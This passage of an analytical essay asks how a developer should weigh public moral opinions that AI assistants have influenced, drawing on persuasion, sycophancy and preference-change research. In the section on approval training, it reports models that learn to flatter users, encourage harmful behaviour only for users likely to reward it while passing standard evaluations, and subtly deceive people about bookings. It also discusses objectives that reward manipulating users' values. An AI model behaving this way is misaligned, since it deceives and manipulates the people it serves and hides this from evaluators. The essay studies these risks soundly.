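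That seems to conflict with the experiments on moral advice, which mostly found AI and human advisers about equally influential. But many of those experiments compared identical or similar advice, while here the AI could write as much as it liked. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received another eight hours of coaching.

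Persuasive power still doesn't discredit an opinion by itself. A clear proof persuades nearly everyone who follows it, and that doesn't make their agreement less credible. None of the three replies justifies a blanket rule against AI-influenced opinions, so the developer has to look at how the influence worked.

### Three parents with the same verdict

Nadia, Helen and Tom all tell the survey that secret reading is wrong, and all three changed their minds after consulting the assistant.

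Nadia thought that reading her daughter's messages would keep the girl safe, until the assistant told her that teenagers who discover this often move their conversations to hidden accounts. If that is true, Nadia learned a fact, which the developer can check directly and should count once, however many parents heard it. Her own contribution is the judgment that parents shouldn't secretly read their children's messages if doing so drives teenagers into hiding. That judgment would still hold even if the claim about hidden accounts were false. A thousand parents who heard the same claim may each have made the judgment for themselves, so the developer could learn a lot by asking them what they would think if the claim were untrue.

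Helen tested the assistant's argument that a parent who would be ashamed to be caught reading the messages shouldn't read them. She tried it on other cases and noticed that she would also be embarrassed if her son caught her wrapping his birthday present, so shame at being caught couldn't by itself make an act wrong. She decided that the argument held only for secrets that would hurt the other person, and accepted it in that form. The developer can examine the argument itself, and Helen's acceptance adds support to the extent that she would have rejected a bad one. Her correction didn't come from the assistant, so it deserves the weight of an independent opinion.

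Tom believed that a father sometimes has to look. For an hour the assistant met each of his objections with a dozen claims he had no time to check, and praised his open-mindedness whenever he yielded a point. He finally agreed with the assistant, though he couldn't say which claim had persuaded him. This leaves the developer with no reason to evaluate for Tom's new opinion, and no sign that he used his own judgment in reaching it. If the developer recorded Tom's opinion before the conversation, that is better evidence than his opinion now.

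*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that most users are like Helen. The paper distinguishes deferring to an adviser from changing one's mind because of the adviser's reasons. Its three studies used everyday dilemmas between helping oneself and helping others. In one, participants received advice from a real language model, and whether its earlier advice had been sensible or irrelevant made no difference to how far they followed it. In another, the model backed its recommendation with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, though absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive.

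If reasons had persuaded people, advice with good reasons should have persuaded them more than bare advice, but it didn't. Reasons might still have mattered, because people told to help someone can easily think of a reason themselves. This explanation is less likely for secret reading, where the considerations conflict. Landes and colleagues think people judge each piece of advice by whether it seems good enough, which would place most users somewhere between Helen and Tom. A developer therefore can't assume that users weighed an argument just because its assistant supplied one.

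Many philosophers also object to moral deference because it stunts a person's moral growth or makes her views less her own. These objections don't show that her views are wrong. If she defers to a reliable assistant, she will usually be right. The only problem with counting her opinion as evidence is that the developer has already counted the assistant's.

### Would the method work equally well for a false view?

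This is the most useful test for someone who treats opinions as evidence. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) came close to running it in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them to talk to a model that argued for or against it. Automated fact-checking rated 91 per cent of the theories false and 2 per cent true.

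The researchers told OpenAI's standard GPT-4o that it could lie. It raised belief in a theory by 11.9 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.9 points when it argued against it, a difference that was not statistically significant. So these conversations moved people about as far towards falsehood as towards truth, and a change of mind after one is little evidence that the new opinion is correct. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, it still lowered belief by 11 points when it argued against a theory, but raised it by only 4.6 when it argued in favour. The same model can therefore do much better or much worse on this test depending on its instructions.

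The remaining 4.6 points matter because only about 6 per cent of the claims behind them were plainly false. An AI can mislead people with true statements by leaving out others. Nadia's fact about hidden accounts is a reliable guide only if the assistant would also have told her about teenagers whose parents discovered a real danger by reading their messages.

Averages also hide differences between people. In an earlier experiment with a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, 16 per cent of people moved at least 40 points towards the AI's side when it argued against a theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued in favour. By Goldman's ratio, observing a shift that large would multiply the odds that the AI was on the right side by about 2.3. Part of the gap may exist because participants began at about 55 on average and had slightly more room to fall than to rise.

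Tom's conversation looks bad by this test. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the average number of checkable factual claims in their conversations accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasion between 13 groups. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75 per cent. Participants' suspicions that their partner had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with how many of its claims were wrong. These are correlations, but they suggest that making many claims persuades people whether or not the claims are true.

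Nobody has an agreed list of false moral views to test with. The nearest substitute is the experiment described earlier, which randomly assigns people opposite advice. The test's result also depends on how the developer describes the method. "Giving people arguments" and "giving people sound arguments" both describe Helen's conversation, but the first can also persuade people of false views, while the second rarely does. The developer should use a description that someone could follow without knowing the right answer, such as "answer every objection with a dozen claims that the user can't check".

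### Would the person endorse the influence, and could they have resisted it?

Costello and colleagues also told participants when the AI had misled them, and had the AI rebut its own false claims in a second conversation. Among people whom standard GPT-4o had persuaded to take a conspiracy theory more seriously, average belief fell by 15.4 points, ending 3.2 points below its level before the first conversation. On average, people gave up the influenced belief, but the result doesn't show how much of the change came from the disclosure and how much from the rebuttal. The fall below the starting point suggests that the second conversation was persuading people too. If a developer asked its own assistant to explain how it had influenced someone's opinion, the explanation could itself persuade the person to endorse that opinion.

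A general notice probably isn't enough, since warnings didn't protect users of biased autocomplete. To give an informed answer, Tom would have to know what happened in his own conversation, including which claims were wrong and whether the assistant would have praised him for taking the opposite view.

People flattered by an AI are especially likely to endorse its influence on them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their past with a model that took their side or with one that didn't. On seven-point scales, the flattered group rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to make amends. They also rated the model's replies as better and trusted it more. There was no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from the other model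 persuading people that they were at fault. The flattered group was surer of its judgment even though its model mentioned the other person in the conflict less often.

Endorsement is therefore weak evidence that the influence was acceptable, while rejection is strong evidence that it wasn't. A deeper difficulty is that people judge an influence by values the same influence may have given them. For example, a man who grew up in a strict sect may approve of his upbringing only because it taught him the sect's values.

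The last test is whether the person could have resisted. Among Hackenburg and colleagues' participants who began by opposing a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with between 24 and 34 per cent after talking to people. About half of the opponents still didn't support the policy after talking to the AI, so it was far from irresistible. But the test gives the wrong answer for good influence. Once Nadia had verified the fact about hidden accounts, she couldn't easily have gone on disbelieving it, and she shouldn't have. A better test is whether she would have resisted a false claim, which is the test about false views applied to one person. A reduced ability to resist is still a warning sign worth checking for, because tiredness, distress, a stream of claims and no time to look anything up all make someone less likely to catch a mistake.

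The table applies the tests to the three parents.

| | Nadia learned a fact | Helen tested an argument | Tom gave in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would it work equally well for a false view? | No, if the assistant gives accurate facts from both sides | Probably not, since she found a flaw | Probably |
| Would the parent endorse it if told? | Probably | Probably | Perhaps, because he enjoyed the praise |
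| Could the parent have resisted a bad case? | Yes, if she could check the claim | Yes | Hardly |
| What should the developer count? | The fact once, and her judgment of what follows from it | The argument once, her acceptance in part and her correction in full | His opinion from before the conversation, if there is a record |

### Ways to change the result

Tom's assistant may have served only to please him, but other parties have reasons to want a particular result. Baum sorts their opportunities to get it by the three decisions behind any aggregate: standing (whose values count), measurement (how to find out what those values are) and aggregation (how to combine them). He also separates design, which sets the rules, from implementation, which applies them. His examples range from asking loaded questions to killing everyone who disagrees. The examples below apply his scheme to the survey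 of parents.

| | Design | Implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Leave out the teenagers | Discourage critics from taking part |
| Measurement | Ask a loaded question | Change parents' views before asking |
| Aggregation | Group the parents so that one view wins most groups | None in Baum's scheme |

Baum calls all of these manipulation, a word he uses broadly enough to cover an ethics lesson as well as a propaganda campaign. This lets him list the risks without first drawing the blurred line between persuasion and trickery, but calling something manipulation in his sense doesn't settle whether it is wrong. His scheme also leaves out influence that serves nobody's purpose. If an assistant shifted parents' views by accident and the developer didn't care which way, Baum wouldn't call it manipulation, but the developer would still be reasoning in a circle if it counted the new opinions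 as independent support.

His warning about survey design also applies to the tests above. There are usually several defensible ways to set up a survey, so a designer can work out which one will produce the answer it wants, choose it and defend the choice on principle. A developer could likewise pick a test of influence that the opinions it likes will pass. It should therefore publish its test, and how much weight an opinion loses by failing, before it sees the results.

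### Models trained on user approval

An AI system can learn to manipulate people even if nobody intends it to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by repeatedly training a small model to produce conversations that simulated users rated highly. When users asked political questions, the model learned to agree strongly with whatever view they seemed to hold, however extreme. In simulated therapy, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour such as drug use when users rewarded that.

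In a further test, only 2 per cent of the therapy users rewarded such encouragement. The trained model identified them from their descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, it showed no difference from the original model. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in the ticket-booking task the trained model stopped lying about successful bookings and instead tried, more subtly, to talk users out of booking. Williams and colleagues chose situations where they expected trouble and did not test real people, so their results show what approval training can produce but not how often it does so.

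Evidence from real users is less dramatic. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. They looked for conversations in which users handed their moral judgments over to the assistant, for instance by repeatedly asking whether they were in the wrong and accepting its verdict. Severe cases made up between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations. Milder cases were more common, especially in conversations about relationships, about 8 per cent of which carried a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions. Users who handed over moral judgments nearly always asked for the verdicts and rarely argued with them.

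The researchers measured the risk of distortion, and in this sample they found no case in which someone's values had actually changed for the worse. This is only weakly reassuring, because they could detect a change only if the user expressed regret in the same conversation, and Tom might never regret his. The ratings also came from a Claude model. They were within one level of human ratings more than 95 per cent of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

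Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations in which users handed over moral judgments to the AI received more approval than average. Approval was well below average when there were signs that a user had acted on a moral judgment that wasn't really their own, or had come to regret it. People may like being told who is right and mind only when they notice the consequences. But the people who leave ratings aren't typical, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious reply.

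Training directly on those ratings would seem to reward the assistant for taking over people's moral judgments. Developers usually train on the predictions of a preference model instead, as in RLHF. The researchers tested one on 360 artificial prompts written to invite replies that take over the user's moral judgment. Choosing the answers it scored highest didn't much change how common such replies were, so the standard method neither created nor corrected the problem here.

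There is no reason to expect approval training to favour one side of the secret-reading debate. It would mainly entrench the views parents already hold, as flattery generally does.

### Developers and outside parties

A developer can push all its users in one direction. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides of a debate have the same AI, the company that built it can favour one side by deciding which positions the AI will argue for. Costello and colleagues found that standard GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories in 97 per cent of the conversations where they told it to, while the newer GPT-5.2 almost always refused. Few people would object to that refusal, but if an assistant argued readily against secret reading and refused to argue for it, a survey of its users' views on the practice would partly measure the company's policy. Baum compares the worst case to a sham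 election, in which the organiser uses the result to justify what it had already decided.

Neither paper reports a developer doing this to win a consultation, and a developer could do it unintentionally. A cautious company might stop its assistant from defending secret reading because it fears helping abusive parents. The company should disclose such rules along with the survey results, since readers can't otherwise tell how much of the agreement the rules produced.

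Outside parties can also reach the public through AI. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. In their tests against professional fundraisers, AI moved people's policy opinions 5.9 points further and, in a separate experiment, persuaded people to give about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity. But the participants were paid volunteers, and a campaign would struggle to keep an unwilling stranger talking for 14 minutes, the length of a typical policy conversation in the study.

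When the researchers surveyed people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. No effect on donations was detectable after about four and a half months. A campaign that talked to a tenth of the participants just before a consultation could therefore move the average by about 1.3 points, but by only 0.2 if it had talked to them the previous winter. A developer could collect opinions at several unannounced times and compare them, though this wouldn't reveal the influence of its own assistant, which people consult all year round. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

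Baum adds routes that bypass the public altogether, such as hacking the system or putting pressure on its designers. (People can also misreport their own views, which requires different remedies.)

### Who decides which influence is acceptable?

Baum argues that a developer can't avoid imposing its own values by asking the public which kinds of AI influence to accept. The public's combined opinion can't determine who has standing (whose opinions count), how opinions are measured or how they are combined, because someone must decide those things before a combined opinion exists. Baum reports that Mahendra Prasad calls this the democratic imposition problem. The standard for good and bad influence must also be decided beforehand, because it affects which opinions are included.

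Suppose 1,000 parents vote on whether to give full weight to opinions that people took from an assistant without checking. Of these parents, 600 formed their own views that way, and 480 of them vote yes. Only 80 of the other 400 do. If everyone's vote counts, 56 per cent are in favour, but if the 600 are left out, only 20 per cent are. Either way, the result supports the rule used to count the votes. Another vote to choose between the rules would raise the same question about whose votes to count.

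But the problem doesn't always arise. If only 300 of the 600 had said yes, a majority would have opposed full weight under both rules (38 per cent in favour with everyone included, 20 per cent without the 600). The developer could then adopt the result without first settling who should vote. Such agreement is worth checking for, since people who use assistants heavily may well object to flattery, for example, as much as anyone does. But agreement doesn't prove that the result is right, because a thoroughly manipulated public would also agree.

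Baum offers three places to look for a standard, one of which is an existing social choice process, such as the law. Rules that people adopted before AI assistants existed can't be a product of AI influence, so using them as the standard avoids the circularity. But earlier electorates left out women and other groups, and older laws contain little about chatbots.

Another approach is a better account of standing, measurement or aggregation. Political philosophers have proposed relevant principles, such as giving a say to everyone a decision affects, which would include the teenagers. But Baum points out that if only living people have standing, killing opponents doesn't violate any rule about standing, because the dead no longer count. Similarly, if measurement means recording what people think now, changing their opinions before a survey doesn't violate any rule about measurement.

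To close that gap, the developer could try to measure what people would think after careful reflection. One proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, would have an AI system work out the values people would hold if they were as intelligent as the system. That brings the circularity back, because if the AI predicts that well-informed parents would condemn secret reading, the prediction may just be the AI's own opinion. The developer could compare such predictions with what parents conclude after long deliberation without AI, but only on questions for which it had arranged that deliberation.

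The third place is an ethical theory that doesn't rest on aggregating people's values. An AI system could, for instance, aim to increase people's happiness whatever they believe about morality. Nobody could then change its aims by changing public opinion. Baum admits that the designers could still bias such a system and that others could try to alter people's capacity for happiness. The designers would also be imposing a theory that many people reject, and avoiding this is one of the main attractions of consulting the public. If they chose the theory because most people seemed to favour it, they would be relying on influenced opinion again.

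Baum also suggests a hybrid, in which the system follows society's values unless doing so would significantly reduce total happiness. This limits the harm that a manipulated public could cause. It wouldn't help much with secret reading, because people disagree about what would make families happier, and an assistant may have influenced their beliefs about that too.

The regress is less serious for someone who uses opinions only as evidence. An experiment can test whether a method persuades people of opposite views equally well, without a vote on whether the method is acceptable. But some value judgments remain. Suppose Tom changes his mind after the assistant shows him a letter from a girl who felt betrayed when her father read her messages. One person will say that the letter exploited Tom's feelings, and another that it showed him what secret reading does to a child. An experiment could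 measure how much the letter moved him, but the developer would still have to decide whether his feelings had misled him or helped him see something he had missed.

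## Counting people's interests after AI has changed what they want

Opinions that people copied from an AI add little evidence about what is right, but those people still have just as much at stake in the outcome. Suppose 1,000 parents want an AI assistant to help them install software that copies their child's messages to their own phones, and they want this because the assistant recommended it. Their 1,000 opinions may provide only about as much evidence as one independent opinion, but the decision still affects 1,000 households.

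The developer should worry about whether these wishes still reflect what is good for the people who have them. Suppose the assistant exaggerated the dangers of the internet, and every parent therefore overrates the software's benefit to the family by 3 points on some scale. Because these errors are all in the same direction, the total for 1,000 families is 3,000 points too high. The developer should correct this by subtracting 3 points from each family's estimated benefit, while keeping all 1,000 families in the sum.

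That remedy works if the parents are wrong about a fact, but if the assistant changed what they care about, there may be no mistake to correct. Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, points out that we can satisfy a preference by changing the world to fit it or by changing the preference to fit the world. She argues that the second way sometimes seems right. Helping a friend to stop longing for someone who has left him is an example. But if an assistant can change what its users want, the fact that they have what they want no longer shows that it has done them any good.

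### Sour grapes

Philosophers were discussing how circumstances shape what people want long before chat assistants existed. Jon Elster's standard example, from 1983, is the fox who can't reach some grapes, decides that they are sour and stops wanting them. Preferences formed this way are called adaptive. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster thought the change happens unconsciously, to relieve the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. His concept describes only this process and includes no claim about what is good for the fox.

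The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum worried instead that deprived people learn to ask for too little. Their capability approach considers what people have reason to value as well as what they do value, according to *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, which applies these ideas to young people who had rejected higher education. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, similarly separates the two lines of criticism and adds that few writers would ignore adaptive preferences altogether.

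Suppose a father works nights and rarely sees his daughter. The assistant suggests the copying software, and after some months he says he prefers it to talking with her, which he now finds awkward. Elster would object to how he formed this preference, because he stopped wanting to talk only after he had given up on it. Sen and Nussbaum would object that he has lost a close relationship with his daughter, however he feels about it. Now suppose he had plenty of time to talk, and the assistant simply persuaded him to prefer the software. This isn't a case of sour grapes, because nothing was out of his reach, but he may have lost just as much. Elster's concept therefore doesn't cover a good deal of AI influence that the capability approach does.

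### Filtering wishes before counting them

Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, asks what a utilitarian should do about wishes that seem to deserve no respect, such as a sadist's. The usual answer is to give other people rights that protect them. Goodin thinks this gives up on preferences too early, and that we should first try to launder the dirty ones. He argues that a preference is more than a ranking of outcomes. A father may rank the software first because he wants his daughter safe and because the assistant told him, falsely, that most teenagers talk to dangerous strangers. The developer could count his wish for her safety in full and disregard the part of his preference that depends on the false claim.

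A filter of this kind needs a standard that doesn't come from people's preferences. The encyclopedia entry *Preferences* describes the objection that we shouldn't count preferences that result from brainwashing or false information. If that is right, the entry notes, we can't reduce what is valuable to what people prefer, because we need some other value to decide which preferences qualify.

Filtering preferences also invites paternalism. A developer that filters parents' wishes might conclude that they all "really" want whatever its policy team wants. *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* warns that the stricter the requirements for a desire to count, the easier it is to justify overriding the desires people actually have. It reports that Sen and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein would rely on democratic deliberation to deal with adaptation. It also argues that highly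 idealised preferences can't guide a planner, because the planner can't find out what they are.

One reply is that leaving people's preferences alone isn't an option. Kniess (2021) argues in *Libertarian Paternalism and the Problem of Preference Architecture* that the social environment shapes what people want, whereas defenders of "nudging" often say that it only helps people get what they already want. In a later article, *Shaping people's preferences*, he argues that a government may sometimes cultivate a preference openly, as campaigns against smoking do. This argument supports a developer less than a government, because a developer doesn't answer to voters and its evidence about reading teenagers' messages isn't as strong as a health ministry's evidence that smoking kills. The developer can reduce the paternalism by telling the father that the claim about strangers was false and letting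 him revise his own wish, provided that the correction doesn't become more persuasion.

### A model in which values can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal model of the problem. Engineers often describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a single reward function that scores every step. The paper's version adds a person's mindset, which includes any beliefs, moods and preferences that affect how she rates what happens. Each mindset has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change the mindset as well as the world. The paper calls a case normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best according to every mindset she could come to have.

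Suppose an assistant can carry out one of two plans for a father. Plan A is to remind him to talk with his daughter every week about what she does online, and plan B is to install the copying software. The assistant could also nudge him first by dwelling on the dangers of the internet. (The daughter's interests would need figures of their own.)

| | Value of plan A | Value of plan B |
|---|---|---|
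| His original values | 10 | 6 |
| His values after the nudge | 4 | 12 |

The assistant should leave him alone and carry out A, for 10 points, if we judge by his original values, but nudge him and carry out B, for 12 points, if we judge by his later ones. Either choice can be defended as satisfying him.

The designer has to decide which mindset to use for scoring. Three of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare differ only in this respect:

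- real-time reward: the sum over all steps of R(θ at that step, what happens at that step)
- final reward: the sum over all steps of R(θ at the end, what happens at that step)
- initial reward: the sum over all steps of R(θ at the start, what happens at that step)

The table applies all eight to the father, assuming that the nudge costs nothing.

| Objective | Values used to score | What the assistant does | Main weakness |
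|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those he has at each moment | Nudges, then B | Rewards making him easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those he ends up with | Nudges, then B | Ignores everything he wanted before |
| Initial reward | Those he starts with | A | Can lock in values he would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had without the AI | A, unless he would have changed anyway | Gives up on helping him improve his values |
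| Constrained real-time reward | Those he has, with all AI influence on them forbidden | A | Forbids good influence too |
| Myopic reward | Those he has now, looking one step ahead | A | Can't plan, and may still choose influence that pleases at once |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | A or B | The designer must know which set is correct |
| ParetoUD | Every set he could have, compared with inaction | Depends on what inaction means | May forbid everything except inaction |

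Carroll and colleagues compare real-time reward to how some recommender systems learn from clicks, and final reward to standard RLHF, in which raters judge an answer after reading it. An answer that persuades the raters scores well, whatever they would have thought of it beforehand.

A nudge that lowers reward at first can still raise the total if the system plans far enough ahead. Suppose the father's choice recurs every week, and a nudge takes up the whole first week and earns nothing. The assistant would earn 10 points a week by leaving him alone, or 12 a week from the second week on by nudging him. Both totals are 60 after six weeks, and the nudge is ahead from the seventh week on. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases where a change of values is permanent. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change, real-time reward favours influence over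 any sufficiently long period. Shortening the period doesn't always help, since clickbait earns reward immediately and does its harm later.

Judging outcomes by a person's original values can still lead an AI to change those values. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life. An assistant that maximises reward as judged by his initial values pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though each step scores −10 points by the values he then has.

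ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A policy is unambiguously desirable (UD) if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every mindset the person could have. Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD selects those that can't be improved under one mindset without becoming worse under another. Which plans it permits depends on the starting point. If doing nothing is worth 0 to the father under both sets of values, both plans pass and neither beats the other under both sets, so ParetoUD permits either. But if plan A is already running and doing nothing means leaving it on, plan B fails, because under his original values B is worth 6 and A is worth 10.

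Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD, so ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. The first claim isn't quite right, because inaction always passes the first condition but fails the second if some other policy is better for one mindset and worse for none. The worry that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction is still reasonable, and Carroll and colleagues share it. ParetoUD recommends inaction in at least three of the five examples in their own paper. In another, it has an AI make a man more anxious about dehydration so that he drinks more water, a result Carroll and colleagues find hard to assess.

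They also give a reason to doubt that any formula of this kind will work in every case. In one example, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. In another, an AI trainer can nag Diana into exercising. Each would hate this now and welcome it afterwards. The numbers in the two examples are identical, so any objective that uses only those numbers must treat Bob and Diana alike. Someone who wants the AI to leave Bob alone but get Diana moving has to explain how exercise differs from conspiracy theories.

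### Original wishes or current ones

A developer therefore needs a rule for what to count, and there are four main candidates: original wishes, current wishes, wishes after reflection, and welfare measured apart from wishes. Each rule also has to work for minorities whose stated wishes have drifted towards the majority's. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 families are refugees, and a leak of the copied messages could endanger relatives in the country they fled. At first, 80 of the refugee families oppose the software, while most other families want it. The assistant, which has learned mainly from the majority, keeps telling parents that the software is safe, and a year later only 20 refugee families still object.

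If the developer counts original wishes, the father gets plan A and the 80 objections stand. The assistant can't gain anything by changing people's minds, and a minority keeps its recorded position however much the majority's view spreads. But if 60 families changed their minds because the government they feared had fallen, the developer would be enforcing objections those families no longer hold. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) reports that in its simulations, anchoring AI systems more strongly to people's past preferences lowered the population's utility, although systems that updated quickly could offset some of the loss. The paper also cites L. A. Paul's argument that some experiences transform a person's values, and warns that an AI tied to present values might keep people from having such experiences.

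One compromise is the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal to take a weighted average of the values of a person's past, present and future selves. If the father's later values get a weight of w, plan A scores 10 − 6w and plan B scores 6 + 6w, so B wins once w exceeds one third. This calculation counts the values he would have after a nudge even if nobody nudges him. If we count only the values of selves who will actually exist, leaving him alone scores 10 and nudging him and carrying out B scores 6 + 6w, so nudging wins only if w exceeds two thirds. Most people would find it hard to say whether w should be 0.3 or 0.4, let alone which of these calculations to use.

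If the developer counts current wishes, the father gets plan A before a nudge and plan B after it. This treats adults as the authorities on their own lives, but it puts no limit on how an assistant may change what they want. The developer would record 20 objections among the refugees and proceed, without knowing whether the other 60 families had received good news from home or had only heard "it's safe" often enough to accept it.

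*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which examines people's unstable moral feedback, suggests that AI systems should follow legitimate changes of preference but may ignore illegitimate ones. It adds that some people may not have settled views yet, in which case the developer should keep asking. Tests for acceptable influence could help the developer sort the 60 families, so that it counts the current wishes of those who learned something and the original wishes of those who gave in to repetition. It would still need a record of the original wishes, which won't exist for many families.

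### Wishes after reflection

The third rule counts what people would want after thinking carefully. It seems to avoid the faults of the first two, since reflection can undo a bad influence and keep a good one. Kanwal and Tran include a version of it among the limits they propose on how far an AI may change people. They divide preferences into four layers: momentary wants, practical goals, identity and lasting values. One limit caps the conflict that an AI's actions may cause between these layers over time. Another, reflective endorsement, requires that the person, looking back with the values she has at the end, would not much prefer a readily available alternative.

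The father now values B at 12 and A at 4, so he approves of the nudge in retrospect, like the man who approves of his strict upbringing. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar test from Paul and Sunstein, which a nudge passes if people think themselves better off afterwards. They also describe a stricter test from Pettigrew, which requires people to approve both before and after. The father's nudge passes the first test but fails the second, unless he already gave his future values a good deal of weight before the nudge. Kanwal and Tran rely on endorsement too, but they also want limits on manipulation and protection for people's beliefs.

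A survey by Hobbhahn and Landgrebe, part of a 2022 research programme on AI safety, offers some evidence on whether the public would accept the results of reflection. They asked about 1,000 American online workers, who were not nationally representative, how a society should settle moral disagreements. Participants rated seven methods, including democracy, debate between experts and thinking about the issue for a very long time. One scenario described a future society whose members were much smarter and better educated than people today, considered every perspective and wanted the best solution. On average, participants agreed that most of the methods would produce good policy. Their agreement fell when they were asked to imagine that the result contradicted their own view on abortion, but it stayed positive for every method except asking friends and family.

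This suggests that people who disagree about a moral question may still agree on how to settle it. But most participants also expected each method to favour their own view, which probably explains some of their support. People also tend to agree with whatever a survey proposes, and it is easier to accept losing in a hypothetical case than in a real one. In a second survey, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe found that changing the wording made little difference, but agreement fell when they reminded people that the decision-makers had flaws or said that the decision-makers held different political or moral views.

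Agreement fell much further when benevolent AIs replaced the wise humans of the future society. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe conclude that people will hand decisions to a process as long as trustworthy humans control it. The comparison is between two separate surveys, but participants answered the repeated questions similarly in both, so a difference between the samples probably doesn't explain the drop. The survey asked about AIs that make the decisions, and people might be happier with an AI that only helps them think.

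Help of that kind can make the process circular again. If the assistant that made the father worry about the internet also chooses what he reads while he reflects, he may well arrive at 12 for plan B again, with more confidence. The AI can cause this without lying, by deciding which considerations come up first, which objections get an answer and when he has thought enough. A developer could check for this by randomly giving parents assistants with opposite leanings, or none. If the parents' conclusions still agree, that is better evidence of what parents want on reflection, although the assistants might all overlook the same thing.

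Reflection without any AI is slow, and it won't always remove influence that people have already absorbed. Carroll and colleagues also doubt that anyone can be fully informed, impartial and calm, which some philosophers use as the standard. The realistic version of this rule counts what people want after a few good discussions, which is a weaker standard than what they would want after ideal reflection.

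For the refugee families, the result depends on who they discuss the question with. In a mixed group of ten parents, on average one would come from a refugee family, and the danger to relatives abroad might never come up. An assistant that summarised what most parents say would be even less likely to mention it. If the refugee families first met separately, some of the 60 who dropped their objection might remember why they had objected, and could then explain it to everyone else.

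### Welfare measured apart from wishes

The fourth rule counts how well people's lives go instead of what they want. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) takes this approach by applying the capability approach to AI. It argues that satisfying a preference an AI induced isn't the same as the flourishing that comes with a commitment the person has made with good information, endorses on reflection and can still revise. It also describes how an AI could do everything a person asks while gradually making her less able to change her mind. In the father's case, the developer would ignore both the 12 and the 10, and ask whether his daughter is safer, whether she still confides in him and whether he could easily switch the software off.

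Under this rule, the developer gains nothing by nudging the family unless the nudging makes the family's life better. This is also the only one of the four rules under which the developer would notice the danger to the refugees' relatives even if no refugee had ever objected. But someone has to write the list of things that make a life go well. If the developer bases the list on surveys of the majority, it may include online safety and school results but omit relatives abroad, the minority's main concern. The minority would then lose influence again, having already lost it when its wishes drifted.

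The measure of welfare also matters. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, a forum essay, describes a pill that would make a happy person abandon her career, her goals and the people she loves, but leave her happier over her lifetime. If welfare is just feeling good, she should take it. The essay argues that taking the pill could be worse for her if she would rather honour the attachments she has. A measure based on capabilities avoids some of this difficulty because it can count close relationships as valuable in themselves. But it could still allow the pill to replace her family with a different one, so the measure also has to take her own wishes into account.

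### When the rules disagree

Sometimes the developer can avoid choosing between the rules by finding another plan. Suppose plan C is software that alerts the father only to specific signs of danger. His daughter knows about it, and it switches off after a month unless they both renew it. He values it at 9 both before and after a nudge, which is 1 point below the best plan by his original values and 3 points below by his later values. Plan A could be 8 points worse than the best plan and plan B 4, so C has the smallest worst-case loss. The calculation assumes that a point means the same before and after the nudge, which philosophers dispute. It also assumes that the father reports his values honestly, which he may not do if he knows how the developer will use them.

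A similar plan for all 1,000 families might keep the copied messages on each family's own phones, so the company has nothing to leak. This would remove most of the danger that the 80 refugee families objected to and give the other parents the software they want. The developer would also no longer have to work out which of the 60 changes of mind were genuine.

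## Handling people who misreport their views to steer the model

If the developer chooses between plans by adding up parents' reported scores, a father who mildly prefers the copying software can help it win by claiming he couldn't manage without it.

### Averages, medians and exaggeration

Suppose five parents rate how firmly the assistant should condemn secret reading, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (absolutely). Their true views are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and each wants the result to be as close as possible to their own view. If the developer uses the mean, honest answers give 5. The parent whose true view is 8 can bring the result closer to it by reporting 10, which raises the mean to 5.4.

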